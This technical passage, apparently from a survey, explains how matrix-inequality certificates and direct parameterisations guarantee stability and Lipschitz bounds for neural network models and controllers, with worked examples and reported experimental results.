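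$$y_t=Cx_t+Du_t+D_ss_t ,$$

where $s_t$ holds the neurons' outputs. The network also feeds its previous output back into its state. During training, the measured output of the real system takes the place of that feedback. The states then don't depend on the unknown matrices, and a single simulation computes them all. What remains is a linear regression of the measured outputs on $x_t$, $u_t$ and $s_t$. The internal matrices satisfy a contraction inequality, so the arbitrary starting state soon stops mattering.

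When the finished network runs alone, it has to feed back its own predictions. The trained matrix $C$ then becomes part of the loop and can make it unstable even if the internal matrices contract. Ravasio and colleagues therefore add a linear matrix inequality that guarantees

$$V_{t+1}-V_t\le-\Delta x_t^\top Q_x\Delta x_t+\Delta u_t^\top Q_u\Delta u_t ,$$

from which δISS follows.

The distance matrix in this condition multiplies the output matrices, so the method uses the products as unknowns. The problem is then exactly least squares only if a certain matrix is proportional to one computed from the data, which usually conflicts with the stability constraint. The method therefore penalises deviations from proportionality instead of forbidding them. The stability guarantee still holds, but the solution may not be the best stable fit because the solver optimises a relaxed problem. The regression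 also fits one-step-ahead predictions that use measured feedback, although the finished model has to simulate many steps without it. Measurement noise can bias the regression further. A slower variant assumes a known limit on the noise, samples models consistent with the data, and keeps the one whose simulation best matches separate validation data.

The least-squares version was compared with two standard recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, on a simulated process that neutralises an acid stream. Training for both networks also enforced incremental input-to-state stability (δISS). The models were compared by fit, where 100% is a perfect match.

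| Model | Fit on test data | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Convex training, δISS as an LMI | 92.1% | 1.1 s |
| GRU with δISS | 93.5% | about 50 min |
| LSTM with δISS | 93.9% | about 75 min |

The convex method fell short of a perfect fit by about 30% more than the LSTM did, but it trained roughly 4,000 times faster. An engineer could use the time saved to try many choices of the internal matrices, which training cannot improve.

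The method can also copy the structure of a plant made of connected units. Each unit's part of the model is trained locally, using data exchanged only with neighbouring units. In a simulation of two chemical reactors and a separator, the average fit was 84.0% with least squares and 85.2% with the slower variant, compared with 75.4% for connected GRU models. About 40% of the gap between least squares and the GRUs comes from one of the twelve outputs, the liquid level in the separator. This test imposed the plant's structure but not δISS. Guaranteeing δISS for the whole model requires one inequality that couples all the units, and Ravasio and colleagues leave solving it in parallel to future work.

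### When the true system is not stable

A stability constraint safeguards the model, but it also assumes that the system being modeled is stable in the same sense. If that assumption is false, more data can't correct the model, because no weights that satisfy the constraint describe the system.

A tank with an inlet and no outlet is a simple example of a system that no contracting model can match exactly. Its level follows $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, so a difference between two starting levels never shrinks. The closest contracting models replace $x_t$ with something like $0.99x_t$. In such a model, the difference shrinks by less than 10% over ten steps, so a short test might not reveal the error, but it shrinks by 63% over a hundred. With a constant inflow of one unit per step, the model's level settles at 100, while the real tank's level keeps rising until the tank overflows.

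Other systems have several resting points. The rule $x_{t+1}=\tanh(2x_t)$ settles near 0.96 or $-0.96$, depending on the sign of the starting value, so it can store one bit. In a contracting network, the effect of the starting state fades, so the network cannot have two resting points under a constant input. It also can't reproduce a chaotic system, in which nearby trajectories move apart. Ravasio and colleagues say their framework does not yet cover chaotic systems or systems that accumulate their input, like the tank.

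One remedy is to require stability only where the model will operate. *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* (University of Stuttgart, 2026) describes such a method by Frank, Shakib and Staab. The method uses a deadzone activation function, which outputs zero for small inputs, and constraints on that function that need to hold only within a region. The resulting linear matrix inequalities guarantee that trajectories starting in a certain set of states never leave it. In numerical tests, the method identified systems that globally constrained methods could not. The user has to check that the model starts inside the set, because the guarantee doesn't cover trajectories that start elsewhere.

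## Stability constraints on neural network controllers

When a neural network controls a machine (the "plant" in control engineering), stability is a property of the whole feedback loop. A stability certificate therefore has to include the plant's equations as well as the network's weights.

### The closed-loop inequality

Take a linear plant and a controller with one hidden layer and no biases:

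$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad u_t=W_1w_t,\qquad w_t=\Phi(v_t),\qquad v_t=W_0x_t .$$

The state $x_t$ measures how far the plant is from the desired resting point. A tanh or ReLU network without biases gives a zero command at $x=0$, so the plant stays there. The certificate has to prove that the plant also returns to $x=0$ from other states.

Contraction compares any two runs. Here it is enough to compare one run with the resting point, so each neuron's constraint only needs to cover chords that start at the origin:

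$$(w-\alpha v)(\beta v-w)\ge0 .$$

Control engineers call this a sector constraint, because it confines the graph of the activation function to the sector between two lines through the origin, with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combine it with a Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^\top Px$, which acts like an energy:

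1. The energy must fall at every step, so $(Ax+Bu)^\top P(Ax+Bu)-x^\top Px$ must be negative.
2. The neurons' constraints, weighted by their multipliers, give $2\sum_i\lambda_i(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i-w_i)\ge0$.
3. If the sum of these two expressions is negative for every nonzero pair $(x,w)$, the first must be negative on its own.

With upper limits of 1 and the lower limits $\alpha_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the third step requires

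$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top PA-P-2W_0^\top D\Lambda W_0&A^\top PBW_1+W_0^\top(I+D)\Lambda\\ \star&W_1^\top B^\top PBW_1-2\Lambda\end{bmatrix}\prec0 .$$

The star stands for the transpose of the opposite block, and $\prec0$ means that the matrix is negative definite. For given weights and sector limits, the inequality is linear in $P$ and $\Lambda$, so a semidefinite solver can search for both. During training, the weights are also unknown, and $P$ and $\Lambda$ multiply them.

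### Bounds that hold near the resting point

With $\alpha=0$, the sector constraint allows $w=0$ for every input, which describes a controller that does nothing. The certificate would then have to prove that the plant is stable without control, which is impossible if the plant is unstable.

A tighter bound holds if the neuron's input stays between $-\bar v$ and $\bar v$. In that range, the graph of tanh lies between the line with slope $\alpha=\tanh(\bar v)/\bar v$ and the line with slope 1. For $\bar v=1.915$, this gives $\alpha=0.5$. The slope limits used for contraction would help much less, because the slope of tanh itself is only 0.083 at $\bar v$.

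The proof then also has to show that the inputs stay in range. Write $W_{0,i}$ for the $i$-th row of $W_0$. If

$$W_{0,i}\,P^{-1}\,W_{0,i}^\top\le\bar v_i^2\qquad\text{for every neuron }i,$$

all states in the ellipsoid $x^\top Px\le1$ keep the inputs in range. From such a state the energy falls, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid, and the argument repeats. Every run that starts in the ellipsoid therefore converges to the resting point. The set of all starting states that return is the region of attraction, and the ellipsoid is a proven part of it. In deeper networks, interval arithmetic turns the range of the first layer's inputs into ranges for the later layers.

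A larger $\bar v$ allows a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sector, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values. They analysed a controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons that keeps a car in its lane. With sector constraints alone, the certificate failed for $\bar v$ above 0.67. Adding constraints that link each neuron's behaviour at successive time steps raised this limit to 1.4. With $\bar v$ fixed at 0.6, the added constraints increased the determinant of $P^{-1}$ by a factor of 3.4. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state, so the volume grew by about 85%.

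### A scalar plant with one neuron

Let the plant be $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ and the controller $u_t=-\tanh(x_t)$. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. Only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $P$ matters for the inequality, so set $P=1$:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.44-2\alpha\lambda&(1+\alpha)\lambda-1.2\\(1+\alpha)\lambda-1.2&1-2\lambda\end{bmatrix}\prec0 .$$

With $\alpha=0$, the first entry is 0.44 whatever $\lambda$ is, and the certificate fails. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the matrix is

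$$\begin{bmatrix}-0.56&0.3\\0.3&-1\end{bmatrix},$$

which is negative definite because both diagonal entries are negative and $0.56\cdot1$ exceeds $0.3^2$. Every starting state between $-1.915$ and 1.915 therefore returns to zero.

Widening the range lowers $\alpha$, and a suitable $\lambda$ exists as long as $\alpha$ is above 0.2, so $\bar v$ can reach almost 5. The true region of attraction also ends at 5, because there the plant drifts outwards by 1 per step and the controller's command can never exceed 1. From $x=6$, the next state is 6.2, and the state keeps growing. The certificate is exact in this example, but with several neurons and states the ellipsoid is usually smaller than the true region.

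### Imitating an expert

In imitation learning, a network learns from recorded pairs of states and commands from an expert, which may be a person or another controller. One reason to imitate a controller is that the network can run much faster. Model predictive control, for example, can be slow because it plans several steps ahead. However, a network that closely matches the recorded commands may still make the control loop unstable.

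Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, therefore trained the controller and its certificate together. After the loop transformation, their problem is

$$\min_{N,Q,K}\ \eta_1\mathcal L(N)-\eta_2\log\det Q_1\quad\text{subject to an LMI in }(Q,K)\ \text{and}\ F(N)\,Q=K .$$

Here $N$ holds the network's weights and $Q$ consists of the blocks $Q_1=P^{-1}$ and $Q_2=\Lambda^{-1}$. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures the imitation error, and the second term rewards a larger ellipsoid. The LMI guarantees that the energy falls and that the ellipsoid lies within the given state limits, so a run that starts inside the ellipsoid never violates them. The equation links the certificate to the weights, and ADMM alternates between updating each.

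They set all biases to zero to keep the resting point in place, and noted that this arguably underuses the network. With tanh neurons, zero biases also force the controller to be symmetric, so the command changes sign when the state does.

They tested the method on three linear models:

- For an inverted pendulum, a network with two layers of ten neurons imitated a model predictive controller. The certified ellipsoid fitted tightly inside the limits of 2.5 radians and 6 radians per second.
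- For the pitching motion of a small-scale aircraft, the expert was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller. The networks' ellipsoids were larger than the expert's, and raising $\eta_2$ from 5 to 20 enlarged them further but worsened the imitation.
- For a car's position in its lane, raising $\eta_2$ from 100 to 500 increased $\det Q_1$ from 543 to 663, which is about 10% more volume. Simulating 500 steps took about 0.01 seconds with the network and 0.38 seconds with the model predictive controller it imitated.

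The aircraft result is less impressive than it sounds. A linear controller that stabilises a linear plant does so from every starting state, so the comparison only concerns the ellipsoids in which the state provably stays within its limits. This aircraft model is also stable without control, since the eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude 0.93.

Yin and colleagues state that any converged solution is a safe controller. As with Lip-Loop, however, the network matches the certified matrix only approximately. The remaining difference between $F(N)$ and $KQ^{-1}$, in Frobenius norm, was 0.17 for the pendulum controller and 0.14 and 0.08 for the two car controllers. The reported ellipsoids are therefore not strictly certified for the trained networks, and each network would need a final check with its own weights.

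A barrier method could enforce the closed-loop inequality without the loop transformation or a solver, but a feasible starting point is harder to find than for a Lipschitz bound. Sufficiently small weights satisfy a Lipschitz bound, but they cannot stabilise an unstable plant.

When a controller is trained to imitate an expert known to stabilise the plant, a stability constraint adds information that the recorded examples may not contain. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* uses stability and robustness constraints on linear controllers in this way. In experiments for *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021), a stability constraint helped most when the expert barely stabilised the plant and when examples were scarce.

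### Reinforcement learning with projection

Reinforcement learning trains a controller without an expert to imitate. Policy gradient methods run the controller, use the runs to estimate how changing the weights would affect a numerical reward, and adjust the weights to increase the reward. A high reward in the sampled runs doesn't prove that the closed loop is stable.

After each policy gradient step, Gu and colleagues projected the controller onto a convex set of stabilising controllers. LMI-Net, covered in the next section, makes a projection part of the network itself. Gu and colleagues' controllers are recurrent because they measure only part of the state. A controller that measures only a pendulum's angle, for instance, has to estimate the pendulum's speed from earlier measurements.

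They used the global sector from 0 to 1 for tanh, which fails in the scalar example. Their controller can still stabilise an unstable plant because it also has a linear path from measurement to command, which doesn't saturate. In the scalar example, adding $-0.7x$ to the command would reduce the plant's growth factor from 1.2 to 0.5, so a sector that includes zero would no longer be a problem.

The researchers compared projection with plain policy gradient on six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and regulating the frequency of a power grid modelled on New England's. The controllers had 16 internal states and 16 neurons. The plotted runs with projection converged on all six tasks, while plain policy gradient led to diverging runs from some starting states on every task except steering a car, where the plant is stable without control.

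On three tasks, the projected controller reached its best reward after a single step, which suggests that most of the reward there came from the projection. The projection uses the plant's equations and starts from a certificate computed by a classical design method, whereas plain policy gradient receives neither. The comparison therefore shows the combined value of the plant model and the constraint, but not how much each contributes.

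### Uncertain plants and dissipativity

A real plant never matches its model exactly. Robust control splits the plant into a known linear part and an unknown block $\Delta$ that satisfies a stated inequality. Suppose an actuator delivers between 75% and 125% of the commanded force $u$. The error $q=\Delta(u)$ then satisfies $0.25^2u^2-q^2\ge0$, and this inequality can be added to the neurons' constraints in the proof, with its own multiplier. The resulting certificate holds for every $\Delta$ that satisfies the inequality.

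In the scalar example, this uncertainty reduces the region from which the state is sure to return. The weakest permitted actuator can push back with at most 0.75, which balances the outward drift at a state of about 3.75 instead of 5.

An integral quadratic constraint is more general because its inequality only has to hold for quantities accumulated over time. It can describe time delays and dynamics missing from the model. The block may also contain a known nonlinearity that is hard to analyse. For the pendulum, Yin and colleagues put the difference between the angle and its sine into the block. For angles up to 0.73 radians, this difference is at most 8.7% of the angle.

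In *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) extended projection-based training to external disturbances $d$, such as gusts of wind. Their constraint is dissipativity, as in the previous section, but the input is the disturbance and the condition applies to a single run instead of comparing two. The storage function $x^\top Px$ must never rise by more than the accumulated supply $s(d,e)$, where $e$ is the output whose size matters. The supply $\gamma^2\|d\|^2-\|e\|^2$ gives a gain bound of $\gamma$, and a supply of zero expresses stability if $P$ is positive definite.

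Reinforcement learning maximises the reward subject to the hard stability constraint. The reward can come from a simulator more detailed than the model in the certificate, so training can exploit details that the linear part leaves out. The guarantee still applies only to the simpler model and its uncertainty block. The method doesn't need an initial stabilising controller. Junnarkar and colleagues demonstrated it in simulations of an inverted pendulum and a flexible rod on a cart.

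### Finding certificates by adversarial training

Sector constraints discard information even when the nonlinearity is fully known. A certificate that replaces a sine with a sector has to allow for every function in that sector. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, reserve quadratic constraints for the part of the plant that is truly unknown. They replace the matrix inequality with two direct conditions on a region $V(x)\le\rho$:

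- the next state is still in the region, for every permitted disturbance and uncertainty
- $V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\le s(d_t,e_t)$.

The program $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN checks these conditions on the actual nonlinear equations. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on an expression over a box of inputs, and if the bound is too low to decide whether a condition holds, it splits the problem into smaller cases. The storage function no longer has to be quadratic, because $x^\top Px$ is multiplied by a factor that a second neural network can vary with the state, within fixed limits.

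Training adjusts the controller and the storage function together:

1. Draw random states, disturbances and uncertainties from a box, and use gradient descent to search the box for points that violate the conditions.
2. Penalise the violations, and also penalise high values of $V$ at chosen states around the initial region, which encourages the region to grow.
3. When the search has found no violations for a set number of epochs, simulate runs from a larger box and expand the training box to cover those that converge.
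4. After training, fix all parameters and use $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN to find the largest $\rho$ it can verify.

The method applies to discrete-time nonlinear plants with known equations, plus an uncertainty that satisfies a quadratic constraint at every time step. Extending it to integral quadratic constraints is future work. The tests used a pendulum whose motor can deliver only 2% more torque than the maximum torque from gravity. In one test, the method certified a gain bound of 100 under a small disturbance. In the other, it certified stability when the applied torque could differ from the command by up to 25%. The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

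| Method | Area, gain bound | Time | Area, uncertain torque | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Trained storage function and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The largest certified region has 78 times the area of the one from the matrix inequality, mostly because $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN is a better check. With the same controller and the same quadratic storage function, it certifies 51 times the area. Training then adds 52% in the first test and 35% in the second.

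The matrix inequality could probably have certified a larger region. Junnarkar and colleagues kept its matrix $P$ fixed and searched only for the largest $\rho$, whereas the 2020 analysis of car steering let the solver choose $P$ to enlarge the region. The fixed $P$ also came from a design that ignored the motor's torque limit. The 78-fold figure therefore doesn't compare adversarial training with training under a matrix inequality for the same torque-limited motor.

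A pendulum state counts towards the certified area if it lies in the region for some values of the controller's two internal states, so the area may be smaller if the controller always starts at zero. The check also leaves out a small ball around the origin, because $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN can only verify strict inequalities, so behaviour very close to the resting point needs a separate argument.

Verifying a loop with four states and an eight-neuron controller took up to 99 minutes. Methods that split a problem into cases usually slow down sharply as the number of dimensions grows, so the matrix inequality may remain the only practical option for larger plants.

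### When the assumptions are wrong

All these proofs assume that the plant starts in the certified region. For a quadratic certificate, this is easy to check by testing whether $x^\top Px \le 1$. An unexpected disturbance can later push the state out of the region. The neurons' inputs may then leave the range for which the sector limits hold, and the proof no longer applies. For example, the analysis of car steering assumes a straight road, so its certificate doesn't cover the disturbance caused by a bend, although training included bends.

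The plant model can also be wrong. In the imitation experiment, the linear pendulum model treats the pull of gravity as proportional to the angle. At the limit of 2.5 radians, this overestimates the true pull by a factor of four, so the certificate guarantees little about a real pendulum at that angle. A simulation can reveal such an error only if it uses a more accurate model than the certificate does. Gu and colleagues simulated a linear plant in five of their six test tasks. The 2026 certificates use the nonlinear equations but approximate continuous motion in steps of 0.01 seconds, and they don't account for the approximation error.

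An uncertainty set that is too small can make a certificate false without warning. Suppose the actuator in the scalar example delivers only half the commanded force, while the certificate covers a loss of at most a quarter. The state still returns to zero from $x=1$, so a test with small deviations would not reveal the problem. But the true region of attraction now ends at about 2.46 instead of 3.75. A state starting at $x=3$, which is certified as safe, moves to 3.10 and continues to grow.

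## Networks that satisfy the inequality by construction

A direct parameterisation is a formula that turns freely chosen numbers into weights that always satisfy the matrix inequality. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore adjust those numbers without any constraint, and training needs no projections or barriers to keep the weights inside the permitted set.

The network with one hidden neuron, $f(x)=w_1\varphi(w_0x+b)$, shows the idea. Its certificate holds for some multiplier exactly when $|w_0w_1|\le L$. Set

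$$w_0=e^{q},\qquad w_1=L\,e^{-q}\sin p .$$

The product of the weights is then $L\sin p$, whose absolute value is at most $L$ for any $p$ and $q$. The formula produces every permitted pair with $w_0>0$. For $L=1$, this includes $(0.25,\,4)$ and $(4,\,0.25)$, which a fixed multiplier of 1 ruled out.

In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) distinguish this from a convex parameterisation, which restricts the parameters to a convex set. The implicit form of their 2020 recurrent network is convex in this sense, and training it still required a barrier.

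Parameterisations of matrices usually start from a factor $V$, because $VV^\top$ is always positive semidefinite. A direct parameterisation computes the weights from this factor, so there is no mismatch to penalise, unlike in the Burer–Monteiro method of 2019. This is difficult because a certificate has a fixed pattern of zeros and diagonal blocks, which $VV^\top$ generally lacks.

### The Cayley transform

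An orthogonal matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$, so multiplying a vector by it never changes the vector's length. The Cayley transform produces such a matrix from any square matrix $X$:

$$Q=(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z),\qquad Z=X-X^\top .$$

For example,

$$X=\begin{bmatrix}3&0.7\\0.2&-1\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad Z=\begin{bmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad Q=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{bmatrix},$$

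a rotation by about 53 degrees. The transform works for every $X$ because $Zv$ is always perpendicular to $v$. The vectors $v+Zv$ and $v-Zv$ therefore have the same length, and neither is shorter than $v$, so $I+Z$ has an inverse.

A longer version takes a second free matrix $Y$, which need not be square, and returns two blocks:

$$\begin{bmatrix}A^\top\\B^\top\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}(I+Z)^{-1}(I-Z)\\-2Y(I+Z)^{-1}\end{bmatrix},\qquad Z=X-X^\top+Y^\top Y .$$

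These blocks always satisfy $AA^\top+BB^\top=I$. If $X$ and $Y$ are single numbers, $(A, B)$ is a point on the unit circle. For example, $Y=0.5$ gives $(0.6,\,-0.8)$.

### Equilibrium networks

Direct parameterisation of a semidefinite Lipschitz bound began with the equilibrium networks $z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$, whose certificate, as before, is

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda-\frac1LW_o^\top W_o-\frac1L\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda\succ0 .$$

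The matrix $W$ is dense, so there is no pattern of zeros to preserve. In 2020, Revay and colleagues left $U$ and $W_o$ free and computed $W$ from them:

$$W=I-\Psi\Big(\frac1{2L}W_o^\top W_o+\frac1{2L}\Psi^{-1}UU^\top\Psi^{-1}+V^\top V+\epsilon I+S\Big).$$

Here $V$ is any square matrix, $S$ is any matrix with $S^\top=-S$, $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of exponentials, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Substituting $W$ into the certificate with $\Lambda=\Psi^{-1}$ leaves only $2V^\top V+2\epsilon I$, which is positive definite. Conversely, the formula can produce every $W$ that satisfies the inequality.

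The inequality also guarantees that the equation for $z$ has exactly one solution, which is not automatic. The equation $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-1)$, for instance, has the solutions 0 and 1. For a single neuron the guarantee requires $W<1$, and the formula subtracts a positive number from 1. Free multipliers matter here too. The matrix

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0&a\\0&c\end{bmatrix}$$

is acceptable for every $a$ as long as $c<1$, whereas equal multipliers would also require $a^2<4(1-c)$.

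Revay and colleagues say that enforcing the bound takes essentially no extra effort compared with using an equilibrium network without one. Even without the bound, an equilibrium network has to solve an equation, usually by iteration, each time it processes an input.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, adds a memory:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+B_1w_t+B_2u_t+b_x,\qquad w_t=\sigma(v_t),\qquad v_t=C_1x_t+D_{12}u_t+D_{11}w_t+b_v,$$

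with an output that is linear in $x_t$, $w_t$ and $u_t$. The direct parameterisation of 2021 guarantees contraction and, if desired, an incremental quadratic inequality between inputs and outputs, such as a bound on the gain. According to Revay and colleagues, the class contains all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks and all previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks.

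The formula builds on the implicit form from the section on recurrent networks. For the linear part alone, the contraction inequality is

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}E+E^\top-P&F^\top\\F&P\end{bmatrix}\succ0,\qquad F=EA .$$

Instead of looking for matrices that satisfy it, one sets $H=X^\top X+\epsilon I$ with a free $X$ and reads the rest off its blocks:

$$E=\tfrac12(H_{11}+H_{22}+Y-Y^\top),\qquad A=E^{-1}H_{21},$$

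where $Y$ is also free. With a single state, this gives $A=2H_{21}/(H_{11}+H_{22})$. A positive definite $H$ has $H_{21}^2<H_{11}H_{22}$, and the geometric mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their average, so $|A|<1$. If $X^\top X$ has the rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,5)$ and $\epsilon$ is negligible, then $A=\tfrac23$.

Because every choice of parameters is valid, one can also draw contracting networks at random, which a barrier method does not directly allow. Echo state networks, which keep random internal weights and train only the output, need this. RENs are also useful in control. For a known linear plant, the classical Youla parameterisation describes all stabilising linear controllers through one freely chosen stable system. Revay and colleagues use a trained REN as this system to obtain nonlinear controllers that keep the loop stable.

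Solving for $w_t$ at every time step takes the most computation. If $D_{11}$ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so a program can compute them in order without iteration. Revay and colleagues found that this restricted version often performs about as well as the general one.

### Sandwich layers

A feedforward network is also an equilibrium network, one whose $W$ is zero between non-adjacent layers. The formula for a dense $W$ would make those entries nonzero. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) introduces a formula that keeps them zero. It reverses the block factorisation from the barrier method, so the factor is chosen first and the weights are computed from it.

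A factor with blocks $D_i$ on its diagonal and $R_i$ directly below gives the certificate the right zeros automatically. What remains is to make each hidden layer's diagonal block, $R_{i-1}R_{i-1}^\top+D_iD_i^\top$, equal to the diagonal matrix $2\Lambda_i$. The Cayley transform supplies $A_i$ and $B_i$ with $A_iA_i^\top+B_iB_i^\top=I$. Setting $D_i=\sqrt2\,\Psi_iA_i$ and $R_{i-1}=-\sqrt2\,\Psi_iB_i$, with a free positive diagonal $\Psi_i$, makes the block equal to $2\Psi_i^2$. The weights follow:

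$$W_0=\sqrt2\,L\,\Psi_1^{-1}B_1,\qquad W_i=2\Psi_{i+1}^{-1}B_{i+1}A_i^\top\Psi_i,\qquad W_l=\sqrt2\,B_{l+1}A_l^\top\Psi_l .$$

Each weight matrix depends on the free parameters of two neighbouring layers. Regrouping the factors turns the network into a chain of separate layers of the form

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh_{\text{in}}+b\big),$$

which Wang and Manchester call sandwich layers. Each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. To see why, let $\Delta h$ be the change in the layer's input, $\Delta w$ the change in the activation functions' outputs, and $q=\Psi\Delta w$:

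1. Since $AA^\top=I-BB^\top$, the output changes by $\|\Delta h_{\text{out}}\|^2=2\|q\|^2-2\|B^\top q\|^2$.
2. The neurons' quadratic constraints, weighted by $\Psi^2$, give $\|q\|^2\le\sqrt2\,q^\top B\Delta h$.
3. Together these give $\|\Delta h_{\text{out}}\|^2\le\|\Delta h\|^2-\|\Delta h-\sqrt2\,B^\top q\|^2$, which is at most $\|\Delta h\|^2$.

Wang and Manchester prove that the formula produces exactly the networks that satisfy the LipSDP inequality. The two-neuron network that resembles a cosine is one of them. With $L=1$ and $\Psi_1=I$, its weights come from

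$$B_1=-\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_1=\frac12\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad B_2=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both of its weight matrices have a norm of $\sqrt2$, so methods that limit every layer's norm to 1 exclude this network.

To measure how much of the permitted slope a network can use, Wang and Manchester fitted a square wave, whose jumps are best fitted by the steepest possible slope. With a certified bound of 10, they found slopes of 94% of the bound for sandwich layers, 67.9% for SLL, a shortcut layer derived from a smaller semidefinite program, and 64.5% for orthogonal layers. With a bound of 1, the product of the norms of the sandwich network's weight matrices was about 66. If the network uses ReLU, this product makes the sandwich layers' advantage look larger than it is, because $\Psi$ then changes the norms without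 enlarging the set of functions the network can represent.

Sandwich layers trained no slower than simpler orthogonal layers in small networks, but they were slower in large ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one epoch at 3 million parameters took 19 seconds with sandwich layers and 20 with orthogonal ones. At 48 million parameters, sandwich layers took 78 seconds and orthogonal ones 55. The smallest SLL network had 41 million parameters and took 29 seconds. These timings compare only constrained networks, so they don't measure the slowdown relative to ordinary training.

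Wang and Manchester also write that barriers and projections become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. Their own method saves less computation on fully connected layers than this suggests, because the Cayley transform inverts a matrix the size of the layer. The number of multiplications therefore grows with the cube of the width, as it does for the block factorisation.

The saving is much larger for convolutions. A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into many small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform can be applied to each one separately. For 64 channels and images of 32 by 32 pixels, this means inverting 544 matrices of size 64 by 64, which takes roughly 140 million complex multiplications. Factorising the dense block of 65,536 neurons described earlier would take hundreds of trillions.

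### LipKernel

After training a fully connected sandwich network, one can compute the $W_i$ once and discard the free parameters, which leaves an ordinary network. Convolutional sandwich layers are less convenient because the Fourier formula generally produces filters as large as the image, so the finished network must either apply these large filters or keep computing Fourier transforms. The formula also requires wrap-around at the image edges, and the published code accepts only images whose side length is a power of two.

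Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, compute the entries of a small filter directly. They give each layer its own inequality,

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_{i-1}&-W^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W&2\Lambda-X_i\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

which ensures that the output change, measured with the matrix $X_i$, is no larger than the input change measured with $X_{i-1}$. Neighbouring layers share a matrix, so adding up the inequalities cancels everything except the first and last terms, and these give the Lipschitz bound. A layer may therefore amplify some directions if the next layer shrinks them. For fully connected layers the resulting formula is the same as Wang and Manchester's.

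The cosine example shows the benefit of this flexibility. Pauli and colleagues compared the two-neuron network with one whose layers both have norm 1. The slope of a norm-1 network with one hidden layer is a sum over its neurons, and its steepest rise and steepest fall add up to at most 1. It therefore cannot both rise and fall more steeply than 0.5, while the cosine's slope reaches 1 in both directions. The norm-1 network they constructed falls by only 0.35 between $0$ and $\pi/2$, where the cosine falls by 1.

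For convolutions, LipKernel uses the description of a filter with a memory from the section on convolutional layers. Take a filter in one dimension that outputs $k_0u+k_1s$, where $u$ is the current pixel and $s$ the previous one. It has Lipschitz bound $L$ if some $p$ between 0 and $L^2$ satisfies

$$\frac{k_0^2}{L^2-p}+\frac{k_1^2}{p}\le1 .$$

A direct parameterisation first computes $p$ from an unconstrained number and then picks a point in the ellipse that $p$ defines. With $L=2$ and $p=2$, the point $(1,-1)$, which is the filter $u-s$ from the earlier example, lies on the edge of the ellipse.

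In two dimensions, the counterpart of $p$ is a pair of matrices, one for each direction of movement. The equation that determines them has no general solution, but a finite filter uses each pixel for only a few steps. Pauli and colleagues used this to construct one matrix first and then the other. They prove that their filters satisfy the inequality, but not that their construction produces every filter that does. The method also handles zero padding, strides greater than one, and pooling, which condenses neighbouring pixels into one. Max pooling requires a diagonal $X_i$, which restricts the layer further.

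In tests with random weights, evaluating LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, depending on the number of channels and the image size. Sandwich and orthogonal layers took from about 10 milliseconds to more than 10 seconds. Pauli and colleagues count matrix inversions among the Fourier method's costs during evaluation. These inverses depend only on the weights, so a program could compute them once and store them, which would reduce the gap. During training, both methods need inverses at every step.

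### R2DN

*R2DN* introduces the robust recurrent deep network, which removes the equation from the REN by setting $D_{11}=0$. It also replaces the single layer of activation functions with a feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, such as a stack of sandwich layers.

Contraction then follows from the small-gain theorem, by which a loop is stable if a signal always comes back smaller after one trip around it. The inner network never enlarges a difference, so the linear part must have a gain below 1. With one state, this means $|B_1C_1|<1-|A|$. The formula is the same as for the linear part of a REN, except that it adds $C_1^\top C_1$ to the first diagonal block of $H$ and $(EB_1)(EB_1)^\top$ to the second, with $C_1$ and $EB_1$ free.

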